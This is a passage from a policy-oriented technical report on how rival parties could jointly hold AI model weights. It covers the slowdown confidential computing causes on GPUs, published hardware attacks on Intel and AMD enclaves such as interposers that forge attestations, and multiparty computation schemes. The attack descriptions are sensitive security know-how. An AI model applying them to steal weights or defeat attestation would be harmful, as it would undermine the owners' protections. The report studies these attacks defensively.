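Estimates of the slowdown differ more for training than for inference. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 to 13 percent, while Verma and Drean measured 18 to 32 percent for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Verma and Drean's highest figures come from a method that updates only a small set of added weights, so each step involves less calculation and the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time. When they updated all the weights, the slowdown was 18 to 21 percent. A frontier run keeps its GPUs busier than most fine-tuning does, which suggests a slowdown nearer the lower range. But Asad and Grunseid trained only two in-house models, which is too little evidence for a joint project to budget for 10 percent.

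CPU enclaves are useful mainly as a comparison, because CPUs can't replace GPUs for frontier models. On one processor, Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 5 to 6 percent with SGX and 6 to 11 percent with TDX. With two processors, the loss with TDX was 12 to 24 percent, and SGX's overhead reached 230 percent, largely because the software often placed data in the wrong processor's memory. A 70-billion-weight model didn't fit in one processor's memory and needed more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read.

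The same study found that a model runs 2 to 5 percent slower in an ordinary, unprotected virtual machine than directly on the hardware. Asad and Grunseid compared one virtual machine with another, so their figures leave out this slowdown, which a developer who now trains directly on the hardware would have to add.

### Between servers

One server may be enough to run a model, but a frontier training run needs thousands of servers that exchange data at every step. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path from GPU to network card, so the data travels from one GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the receiving GPU.

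The first part of the detour is slow. Asad and Grunseid found that a single CPU core does the encryption for each GPU's link, at about 10 gigabytes per second, and that adding threads doesn't help. Across a network, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 without protection. They also put the overhead of IPsec, a common standard for encrypting network traffic, at up to 90 percent. The owners can't skip this encryption during training, because the servers send one another adjustments to the weights, and an eavesdropper with the starting weights and a record of every adjustment could reproduce the model.

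A rough estimate shows how much this limit could slow a training run. Suppose every server trains its own copy of the 41-billion-weight model from the B200 benchmark, and the servers average their adjustments after each step. At two bytes per weight, the adjustments take up 82 gigabytes, and each server has to send about twice that, or 164 gigabytes. At 40 gigabytes per second this takes 4 seconds, most of which can overlap with the step's calculation of about 14 seconds. At 3 gigabytes per second it takes 55 seconds, four times as long as the calculation. If each of the eight GPUs had its own path at 3 gigabytes per second, the exchange would take 7 seconds and might again overlap with the calculation. The limit comes from older machines, and nobody seems to have measured whether the GPUs in a modern eight-GPU server share one such path or each have their own.

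*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model, and the GPUs average their adjustments by passing them around a ring, an operation called an all-reduce. With n GPUs, an all-reduce takes n − 1 rounds of adding and n − 1 rounds of distribution. In every round, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so it performs 4 × (n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce, or 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model, needed 142 all-reduces per training step, and therefore 1,704 such operations per GPU when trained on four GPUs.

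On four GPUs, GPT-2-XL's training steps took 41.6 times as long with enclaves as without them. The average slowdown over six models was 8.7 times on four GPUs and 16 times on eight. When Lee and colleagues combined GPT-2-XL's gradients into fewer, larger exchanges between GPUs, its slowdown on four GPUs fell to about 3 times.

These numbers are far too high for a Blackwell server. Nvidia had not released suitable drivers, so the researchers emulated the protection on the GPUs' computing cores, whereas Blackwell encrypts NVLink in dedicated hardware. The overhead measured on the B200 was only 10 to 13 percent. Combining exchanges should still help, including between servers, where every exchange adds a fixed overhead and Lee and colleagues expect the CPU's encryption to be the main bottleneck.

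The same limit can affect serving. Some operators process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, passing the intermediate results between them over RDMA. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode but did not test it.

### Direct device access and rack-scale enclaves

Two developments could shrink the problem. The first is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard for admitting a device such as a GPU or a network card directly into a confidential virtual machine, so that the device no longer needs the bounce buffer. If the GPU and the network card both support TDISP, GPUDirect RDMA can work inside the protected boundary. Blackwell's designers planned for this direct access, but the supporting software is late. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their kind of machine,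 and Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in the Linux kernel. TDISP would speed up traffic between the CPU and the GPU and between servers. It would not change NVLink, so most of the 10 to 13 percent that training loses inside a server would remain.

The second is a larger enclave, which Nvidia says covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72. In June 2026 it announced that the platform was ramping into full production. VentureBeat describes AMD's Helios as an alternative built on open standards. In October, Nvidia extended confidential computing to its existing Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026). Google Cloud plans to offer the feature on a version of these racks. Nvidia also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a developer run a model on a rented server without a virtual machine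 and might therefore avoid the 2 to 5 percent overhead of virtualisation.

Treating each 72-GPU rack as one enclave would reduce the number of enclaves in a 100,000-GPU training run from 12,500 to about 1,400. The custodians would have fewer machines to check, and much more of the traffic would stay on NVLink. The racks would still have to communicate over the data-center network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet. Nvidia's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic on Vera Rubin at up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. That would make network encryption fast enough, but the GPUs would also have to reach the network card without going through the CPU.

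NVIDIA promises performance on Rubin "comparable to unencrypted models", but the benchmarks above cover only Hopper and Blackwell. Nobody appears to have published results from a confidential training run across many servers or racks on any GPU generation. Asad and Grunseid used a single server, and Lee and colleagues emulated at most eight GPUs. A joint project could measure the slowdown on a few racks, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier run, and would need the result before choosing a design.

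## Whom must the parties trust when they rely on enclaves?

None of these speed measurements tests whether the enclave works. Asad and Grunseid state that they audited no security property and measured only the protection's overhead. Since October 2025, other researchers have broken the CPU half of that protection several times, once with $159 worth of parts. Some of the attacks require opening the server, which a host state can do at any time.

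### What physical access buys

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) describes an attack on current Intel and AMD servers. The researchers fitted a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic. They also needed control of the server's operating system. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost under $1,000 second-hand, and they assembled it with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

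The researchers used the recordings to extract the key that certifies an Intel processor's enclaves. They did this on machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign an attestation report for any software on any CPU, with no enclave running.

The attack defeated the GPU's protection along with the CPU's, without tampering with an Nvidia chip. The researchers presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, and passed Nvidia's check while running workloads without any protection. A GPU's report proves only that a genuine GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. The CPU enclave has to guarantee that this GPU belongs to this virtual machine, and a forged CPU report can contain any claim the forger chooses.

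The weakness is that when a server processor writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. An eavesdropper can't read the ciphertext but can see when a value repeats. This reveals little about most data, but a program that uses a cryptographic key often picks from a short list of values according to the key's digits, so the pattern of repeats reveals the key. Intel's earlier enclaves on PCs used a stronger method but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted the weaker method to protect a terabyte, about what a large model needs.

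The weights are a poor target for this kind of eavesdropping. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as reading "low entropy" data, meaning data with few possible values, and long runs of weights hardly ever repeat. But a thief who holds the signing key can forge a report and use it to obtain the owners' key, without having to read the weights from memory.

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier. Both used interposers and worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, according to the security news site The Hacker News. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested had a CPU from the Xeon 6 family, which is on Intel's list of affected processors.

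### Old data that still decrypts

In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed how to exploit a second gap in the memory encryption. The processor can tell that a piece of memory is encrypted, but not whether it is the latest version. The attack uses an interposer to drop selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old contents, which still decrypt correctly.

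The parts cost $159 per device, not counting labour and development. An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the board, and can do the rest remotely. The TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which a careful user might notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers read the private memory of another virtual machine and then restored what they had changed, so the victim saw no sign of tampering. This is worse for joint owners than stolen signing keys, because the weights pass through that memory in readable form on their way to the GPU. The researchers also started a virtual machine of their own and made Intel's firmware issue a valid report with the fingerprint of a different, trusted machine. TDX has an optional stricter mode that would stop the attack on other people's virtual machines but not the forged fingerprint.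 The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) adds that the team was releasing the board designs and attack code publicly.

### The makers' answer

Intel and AMD say they never claimed that their products would withstand such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on another attack by people with access to the motherboard. Intel wrote that TEE.fail didn't change its earlier position, which also excludes such attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update can change the memory encryption of existing CPUs. A project that buys these processors will therefore have the weakness for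 as long as it uses them.

For a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, the makers' position is reasonable. The provider guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with machines. The likely thief is a technician who has a few minutes alone with a rack and is afraid of getting caught.

Enclaves in a rival state's building are harder to trust, because the host employs the guards and won't lose customers if it cheats. The model inside may have cost billions of dollars, so the price of an interposer wouldn't deter the host, even if it were the $170,000 that people once thought necessary. De Meulemeester and colleagues list access compelled by law enforcement among the ways an attacker might reach the machine, but a state that ran the data center itself wouldn't need to compel anyone.

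In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) rejects the makers' excuse, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is too harsh on Intel and AMD, who published the exclusion of physical attacks, but it fairly describes what many buyers believe they are getting. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about the applications they broke, which had adopted enclaves to avoid trusting whoever runs the servers, even though the makers leave physical security to that same party.

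NVIDIA advertises confidential computing on Blackwell as protection for "proprietary model weights". Its security model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, assumes an attacker who may have physical access to the host, tap the connection to the GPU and even remove the GPU from the machine. Yet the security model relies on a CPU whose maker doesn't promise protection against taps on the CPU's memory.

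As a stopgap, Chuang and colleagues suggest checking a machine's location or accepting only specific CPUs that users know are in a secure place. Joint owners could do the second fairly easily by recording each processor's identity at installation. This would make keys stolen from other servers useless, but a key stolen from an approved processor would still work. The owners would therefore need shared guards and tamper-responsive enclosures to stop the host from opening the approved servers.

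Attestation alone does not show where an enclave is located. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a user's encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine enclave's evidence while the user sent data to a different, compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

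### Attacks that leave the server closed

Several attacks in 2026 required only control of the host's software, not a circuit board. The makers promise to protect against most of these attacks, and they release fixes. The attacks matter here because the host state controls that software and decides when to install the fixes.

Mior, an attack developed by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with an AMD processor during startup so that the table recording who owns each part of memory stays partly unprotected. The team could then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, and this worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They could also give a malicious virtual machine the fingerprint of a harmless one. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the team's own page, describes the attack as software-only. The attacker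 must control a device such as a graphics card, but an AI server has many suitable slots. The team tested one Zen 5 processor and suspects that the two previous generations are also vulnerable. Two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, corrupted the same table by different means, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior.

*SKYFALL*, a paper from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, describes how privileged software can recover a protected virtual machine's saved state from data that an AMD processor leaves in its cache. In a test, the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key, although they had modified the victim's software to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the program. This matters to joint owners because a host needs only such a key to read its copy of the encrypted weights.

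In August, Intel (2026) disclosed high-severity flaws in the TDX module, the firmware that runs its confidential virtual machines, and released updates. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google also reported that a host can infer sensitive data by watching which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses and when. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), leaves the defence to the software inside the enclave. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, classes all the techniques as known and out of scope. Weights are probably less exposed to this than users' prompts, because multiplying by a matrix uses every weight in the same order whatever its value, while the lookups that turn text into tokens depend on the text.

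| Attack | CPU maker | Must someone open the server? | What the attacker gained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel, AMD | Yes | Signing keys, false attestation | None planned by the makers |
| TDXRay, April 2026 | Intel | No | Clues from patterns of memory use | Careful software inside the enclave |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel, AMD | Yes, once | On Intel, private memory and false attestation | Stricter TDX mode stops part of it |
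| Mior, November 2026 | AMD | No | Private memory, false attestation | Firmware |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD | No | A disk key, in a test | Microcode and firmware |

The fixes take time to arrive. AMD dated its first updates for Mior and Skyfall August 12, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. The server makers then have to issue their own updates. Custodians can refuse a machine whose attestation shows old firmware, so a host that delays updating would lose the use of the model. But custodians can't protect against a flaw they don't know about, and an intelligence service that found a similar one would have no reason to publish it.

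Nobody appears to have published an attack that defeats the isolation inside a Blackwell GPU, but few outsiders have looked, and the detailed study by Gu and colleagues concerns the older H100. For now, the best evidence about Blackwell servers concerns the Intel and AMD processors beside the GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel will phase out SGX in favour of TDX after its Diamond Rapids generation. That should change how Intel machines sign their reports, since an SGX enclave holds the key that Chuang and colleagues stole, but it doesn't by itself repair the memory encryption.

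Enclaves still keep many people from getting the weights. An administrator who could once have copied them over the network now needs an unpatched flaw or physical access to the server. This gives much better protection against outside thieves and disloyal employees, but the owners would be wrong to rely on it against a state that controls the building that houses the server.

### The makers and their governments

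Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. Each holds the root keys behind its products' attestations and firmware, so it could get the same results without an interposer.

A maker could also refuse to vouch for a sound machine. If it revoked the certificates of a jointly owned cluster, every server would fail attestation, and the custodians could not start the model under their own rules even if they all agreed. The United States would in effect have a veto that is not in the agreement. The owners could avoid this by keeping their own list of accepted machines and ignoring revocations, but then they would also miss warnings that a key had been stolen.

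US law is unsettled on whether the government could force a company to do these things. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign a special version of its iPhone software, to let investigators get past the passcode on a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused. The government withdrew after finding another way into the phone, and no appeals court ruled on whether it could compel a company to sign software. A national security demand might stay secret, and the owners of a joint model would then have no way to learn of it.

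Governments have also got what they wanted without compulsion. For decades the CIA, at first together with West Germany's intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. Buying from a neutral country did not protect the customers, because the two agencies had machines rigged so that they could read the customers' messages, as *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020.

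China raised the same worry about Nvidia. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that allow remote access or control. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, argued in a blog post that building in a back door would help hackers.

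The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door, and it had commercial and political reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. Nvidia's denial is plausible, because a discovered back door would ruin its sales abroad. But the company could hardly have proved to a suspicious government that there was none while its firmware remained closed. It also hasn't explained every control that the H100 leaves open to its host, so neither a custodian who fears the United States nor a US ally can rule out a back door among them.

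### Hardware that rivals could both accept

Buying from several makers is the easiest remedy to arrange, but it can increase the number of companies the owners must trust. In a Blackwell server, the weights are readable inside both the CPU and the GPU, so a back door in either is enough to expose them. Putting a third company's chip in the same path would add another company that could betray the owners. Nvidia's newer racks combine its GPUs with its own CPUs, so the owners must trust one processor maker instead of two. Outside researchers don't seem to have published tests of the memory encryption in those CPUs.

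Using chips from several makers helps when no single chip handles the whole secret. Custodians could store their key shares in devices from different companies, so that forging one company's signature would not yield a quorum of shares. They could also run some requests on two makers' chips and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. That would expose a chip that alters results, but not one that secretly copies weights. A project between rivals would presumably include a Chinese maker such as Huawei, and each side would then distrust the other's chips.

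A second approach is for the custodians to inspect the design together. They could not review a whole GPU, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and Nvidia would be unlikely to hand over the plans. They could instead review only the small block of a chip that checks firmware and signs attestation reports. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have jointly developed an open design for this block, called Caliptra, and experts from every custodian could read all of it. They would still have to check that the factory had built the block as designed, and that the closed circuits around it could not bypass it.

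The custodians can check whether chips match their design by taking some apart, which destroys them. Arms-control inspectors have considered a similar procedure for measuring equipment, in which the host supplies many identical devices and the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the custodians buy 100 processors, randomly choose two to run the model, and send 30 of the rest to a laboratory. If the supplier has altered one processor, that processor has a 2 percent chance of being used and a 30 percent chance of going to the laboratory. If the supplier has altered ten, the chance that at least one is used rises to 19 percent, but the chance that at least one goes to the laboratory rises to 98 percent.

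This works for a small inference cluster. A frontier training run might use 25,000 CPUs across thousands of servers. If only one CPU is altered, a sample of 300 would include it about 1 percent of the time. Drawing lots doesn't help either, because the project needs all the servers. Sampling also can't reveal a back door that is part of the official design, because every chip then looks the same.

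The laboratory may miss an alteration even when it has the right chip. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) compared electron microscope images of four chips with design files containing 40 small, deliberate differences. It found 37 and missed three, all on the most modern chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Today's GPUs have much smaller features. The comparison also needs the maker's design files, so the custodians would have to ask Nvidia for valuable trade secrets, and they would reveal any weakness they found to one another.

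Another approach, from arms control, is to use electronics simple enough for both sides to check. Inspectors can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurement could reveal the warhead's design, so the instrument must show only a yes or a no. The host fears that it secretly records more, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to always answer yes. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. It has a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped them all. Its designers also could not have planned a back door for warhead inspections, because nobody at the time imagined it would be used for them.

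Such a processor can't run a language model. At a million cycles per second and roughly a hundred cycles per multiplication, a model that uses 6 billion weights for each token would need about a week per token, even if the 6502 could hold the weights. But a back door that copies weights has to send them out of the building, and the processor could limit traffic on the only outgoing line to, say, 10 kilobytes per second, which is enough for about 2,500 tokens of text per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than three years to leak, even if the compromised chips hid stolen data in every answer. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would still leave a thief needing more than nine months.

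The limit would suit inference much better than training, in which servers exchange enormous amounts of data, possibly between sites. It also protects against a distant chipmaker but not against the host, who could run a second cable or carry out a disk. If the chipmaker's government is also the host, as the US would be for the American half of Forethought's data centers, it doesn't need the back door, because it can open the server.

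## How can several parties run a model that none of them can see?

An enclave decrypts the weights inside a processor, so the owners have to trust the company that made the processor and anyone who can open the server. Multiparty computation (MPC) never decrypts them. Each custodian's computer holds a share of every weight, and the computers calculate the model's answer from their shares while sending one another numbers that look random. Cryptographers worked out the principle in the 1980s, and the difficulty since then has been making it fast enough.

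### Adding and multiplying shares

A layer of a neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose one weight is 7, one input is 5, and three custodians, A, B and C, want to compute their product. As in the earlier example of secret sharing, they keep only remainders after division by 101.

The parties use additive sharing, which is simpler than Shamir's method but needs every share to recover a number. To split the weight 7, they pick two random numbers, 61 and 90, and choose the third, 58, so that the total of 209 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. They split the input 5 the same way, into 14, 77 and 15. Someone with two of the three shares still knows nothing about the original number, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 100.

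The custodians can do addition without exchanging messages. To add the weight and the input, each custodian adds its own two shares, which gives 75, 66 and 73. These total 214, which leaves 12.

Multiplication is harder, because the product includes terms such as A's share of the weight times B's share of the input, and neither of them can calculate that alone. Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. Before the computation starts, the custodians receive shares of three numbers that nobody knows in full: two random ones, here 20 and 30, and their product, 600, which leaves 95. This is called a triple. They then proceed as follows:

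1. Each custodian subtracts its share of 20 from its share of the weight, and its share of 30 from its share of the input.
2. They send one another the results and add them up. Everyone now knows two masked differences: 88, which is 7 − 20, and 76, which is 5 − 30.
3. Each custodian takes its share of 95, adds 88 times its share of 30, and adds 76 times its share of 20. A also adds 88 × 76.

The results are shares of the product because 7 × 5 equals (20 + 88) × (30 + 76) modulo 101. Expanding the second expression, with 20×30 reduced to 95, gives 95 + 88×30 + 76×20 + 88×76 = 10,943, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101.

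| | A | B | C | Total, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 61 | 90 | 58 | 7 |
| Input | 14 | 77 | 15 | 5 |
| Triple, first number | 33 | 52 | 36 | 20 |
| Triple, second number | 81 | 9 | 41 | 30 |
| Triple, third number | 47 | 68 | 81 | 95 |
| Masked weight (everyone sees this row) | 28 | 38 | 22 | 88 |
| Masked input (everyone sees this row) | 34 | 68 | 75 | 76 |
| Result | 9 | 65 | 62 | 35 |

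B sees its own column and the two masked rows. B can't learn anything about the weight from the 88, because every possible weight has exactly one mask that gives 88, and B doesn't know the mask. The custodians can send their result shares to the user alone, who adds them and gets 35.

Each mask must be used for only one secret. If the custodians also used 20 to mask a second weight, 9, they would publish 88 and 90, and everyone would learn that the two weights differ by 2. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models on shares, forbids such reuse for this reason.

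### From one number to a whole layer

A layer might multiply 4,096 inputs by a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, which takes about 17 million multiplications. With a separate triple for each, the custodians would have to publish two masked numbers per multiplication, or 34 million for every word fragment the model reads. They can instead use one larger triple, made up of a random matrix the size of the weights, a random list the size of the input, and their product. They publish the masked weights once and reuse them. For each new input they need a fresh mask and product, but they publish only 4,096 masked numbers.

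*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids triples. It splits each secret into three shares and gives each party two of them, so that A holds the first and second, B the second and third, and C the third and first. At least one party can then calculate each product of two shares. Each party adds up the products it can calculate, masks the sum and sends it to a neighbour, so it sends only one message per output, however many weights feed into that output. The drawback is that any two of the three parties can together rebuild the weights.

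The numbers that pass between layers can reveal the weights, as unencrypted traffic between GPUs can. The custodians therefore need to hide both, even though hiding only the weights would save a lot of work.

### Comparisons and rounding

Between the multiplications, a network applies an activation function to each number. The simplest one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary processor does this in one step, but a custodian can't tell from its share whether a number is negative. The custodians have to convert their shares into shares of the number's binary digits and work out the carries between digits, and some of these steps can't start until messages from the other custodians arrive. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) lists the rounds of messages that each operation needs in CrypTen, an open-source MPC framework. Addition needs none and a matrix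 multiplication needs a small fixed number, but for ReLU the number grows with the length of the numbers in bits.

The custodians also have to compute every branch of a function, because taking a different path for negative numbers would reveal the sign. PUMA approximates GeLU, a smooth activation function, by dividing the number line into four ranges. The result is zero below −4 and the input itself above 3, and two polynomials cover the ranges between. The custodians make three secret comparisons, calculate the result for all four ranges, multiply each by a secret number (1 for the correct range and 0 for the others), and add them up.

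Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, takes more work. In PUMA, the parties first find the largest score by repeated comparison and subtract it from the others. They approximate the exponential of each score by squaring a number five times, rounding after each squaring. Then they multiply each exponential by the reciprocal of the total. A 13-billion-weight model needs 204,800 softmaxes and 71 million activations to read 128 tokens, according to *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024).

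Rounding is the least obvious source of extra work. MPC works with whole numbers, so the parties store a fraction as a multiple of, say, 1/4,096. When they multiply two such numbers, the result has twice as many fractional digits, and they have to drop half of them. They can't do this on each share separately. Suppose A, B and C want to divide their result of 35 by ten and round down to 3. If each of them drops the last digit of its own share, they get 0, 6 and 6, which add up to 12. The shares total 136, which is 35 plus the modulus of 101, and dividing that extra 101 by ten makes the answer about ten too high. To correct it, the parties need another comparison to find out whether their shares add up to 101 or more.

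In CrypTen, each party rounds its own share, which takes almost no computation or communication. Errors are rare when the modulus is very large, but Gupta and colleagues note that later research showed this method to be insecure. Their system, Sigma, uses a secure method that needs more computation and more messages.

Sigma makes up for this with function secret sharing. Before the computation, a dealer (a separate party that only prepares random material) creates two keys for each comparison or other awkward function. Neither key reveals the function. During the computation, the two parties publish the masked number, and each applies its own key to it to get a share of the answer. This replaces many exchanges with one but requires a great many keys, each usable only once.

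These methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. Ma and colleagues found that when Sigma ran BERT-base, an old language model with 110 million weights, it spent 56 percent of the time on softmax, activations, rounding and normalisation (which keeps the numbers in a layer to a standard scale). With FuseFSS, which replaces the part of Sigma that handles these steps, they took 42 percent. In ordinary inference, matrix multiplication takes most of the time. With a model of 1.3 billion weights, FuseFSS spent 1.0 of its 5.1 seconds on rounding, more than on softmax and activations together.

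### How many members may collude, and whether they may cheat

Every MPC protocol keeps its secrets only if no more than a stated number of parties collude. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the natural assumption is that all the other parties may be malicious, so each party needs to trust only itself. Protocols that are secure under this assumption are slow, so designers often assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the parties do not collude. To go faster still, some have a few servers compute on behalf of all the parties, who must then trust that the servers' operators don't collude.

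Assuming an honest majority doesn't suit a joint project well. Forethought's plan, for example, has a quorum of six founders out of nine, so five founders who collude should learn nothing, but five is already a majority. The usual honest-majority protocols, which use Shamir secret sharing, also can't work with this quorum. A 6-of-9 scheme uses polynomials of degree five, and multiplying two shares gives a point on a polynomial of degree ten. Determining that polynomial takes eleven points, and nine founders can supply only nine. If the founders lowered the degree to four, all nine would have to stay online for every multiplication, and any five of them could rebuild the weights.

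Triples solve this, because the founders then only have to add shares and publish masked numbers, which any six of them can do. If the founders can't rely on an honest majority, they need either a dealer they all trust to make the triples or slower cryptographic protocols to make them jointly.

The other assumption is about cheating. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may send anything. In the example above, suppose B adds 1 to its share of the masked input, so that everyone works with 77 instead of 76. The result becomes 42 instead of 35, and the difference, 7, is the weight. To calculate this, B needs the results of an honest and a dishonest run on the same input, which it could arrange if it also uses the model. In the last layer of a real model, one such change shifts the scores of all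 possible next tokens by a whole column of weights. Showing users only the chosen token instead of the scores makes this much harder to exploit.

Protocols that withstand cheating attach a secret tag to each shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a key that the parties also hold only in shares. To go undetected, a cheater who raises a number by 1 would have to raise its tag by the key, which it doesn't know. With a modulus of 101, a guess would have a 1 in 101 chance of being right, but real systems use moduli so large that guessing almost never works. If the tags fail a check, the honest parties stop. This protection requires the parties to calculate every tag as well as every number, and to do much more preparation.

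A joint project of states would need the strong version of both assumptions, because its members routinely spy on one another and the weights are valuable enough to cheat for. Allied members might also collude, so the weights should stay secret from any group smaller than the quorum.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examines 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. Of these, 55 are secure only if the parties follow the protocol, which is called the semi-honest assumption. Only four withstand cheating, and the assumption is unclear for the other three. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025) notes that the semi-honest assumption usually suits parties who already have a basic level of trust in one another.

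Stronger protection may be getting faster. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-party system that withstands one cheating party, and report that it runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, not counting preparation. But GPT-2 has only 124 million weights, and two colluding parties would be a majority of the three. The *Communications of the ACM* article describes a less encouraging result for databases. Senate, which keeps its data secret even if all parties but one cheat, was up to 145 times faster than earlier protocols of this kind but could still handle only tens of thousands of rows.

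Sigma and FuseFSS, the fastest systems for large models, use two semi-honest parties and a dealer. The dealer knows every mask, so if it colludes with either party, it can subtract the masks from the numbers that party has seen and recover everything, including the weights. The members of a joint project would have to find a dealer that none of them could bribe, infiltrate or pressure, and the history of Crypto AG suggests that basing the dealer in a neutral country would not guarantee this. Function secret sharing, which both systems use, also becomes much less efficient with more than two parties, so nine founders might have to split into two camps, each running one server, and trust the camps not to collude.

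### Speed so far

In 2023, Dong and colleagues became the first to run a model of 7 billion weights under MPC. Their system, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, using three computing parties connected by a fast local network. It assumes that at most one party is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn the others' secrets. Das and colleagues, using PUMA's results, give 164 seconds as the time for each further token once the parties have processed the prompt.

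A year later, Sigma processed 128 tokens with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 in 23 seconds and with the 13-billion version in 38. Each of the two parties had one A6000, an Nvidia workstation GPU, and a 9.4-gigabit link joined them. The answers were about as accurate as those of the unprotected models. The times leave out the dealer's work. Sigma also doesn't suit a joint project as tested, because one party owns and knows the weights, and they are hidden only from the other. Its calculations use masked weights, so joint owners could probably start from shares of the weights instead, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test this.

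FuseFSS, presented in 2026, appears to be the fastest at this size. With one Blackwell workstation GPU per party, it processed 64 tokens in 8.9 seconds with LLaMA-7B and 10.6 seconds with the 8-billion-weight LLaMA 3.1. Ma and colleagues designed it mainly to protect users' prompts and treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, but they write that it also works with shared weights.

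| System | Parties | Model | Hardware | Time for one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, 2023 | Three, one may be semi-honest | 7 billion weights | Local network, 20 gigabits per second | About 5 minutes |
| BumbleBee, 2025 | Two, without a dealer | 7 billion | CPUs | 14 minutes |
| Sigma, 2024 | Two and a dealer | 7 billion | One A6000 GPU each | 23 seconds |
| Sigma, 2024 | Two and a dealer | 13 billion | One A6000 GPU each | 38 seconds |
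| FuseFSS, 2026 | Two and a dealer | 7 billion | One Blackwell GPU each | 8.9 seconds |

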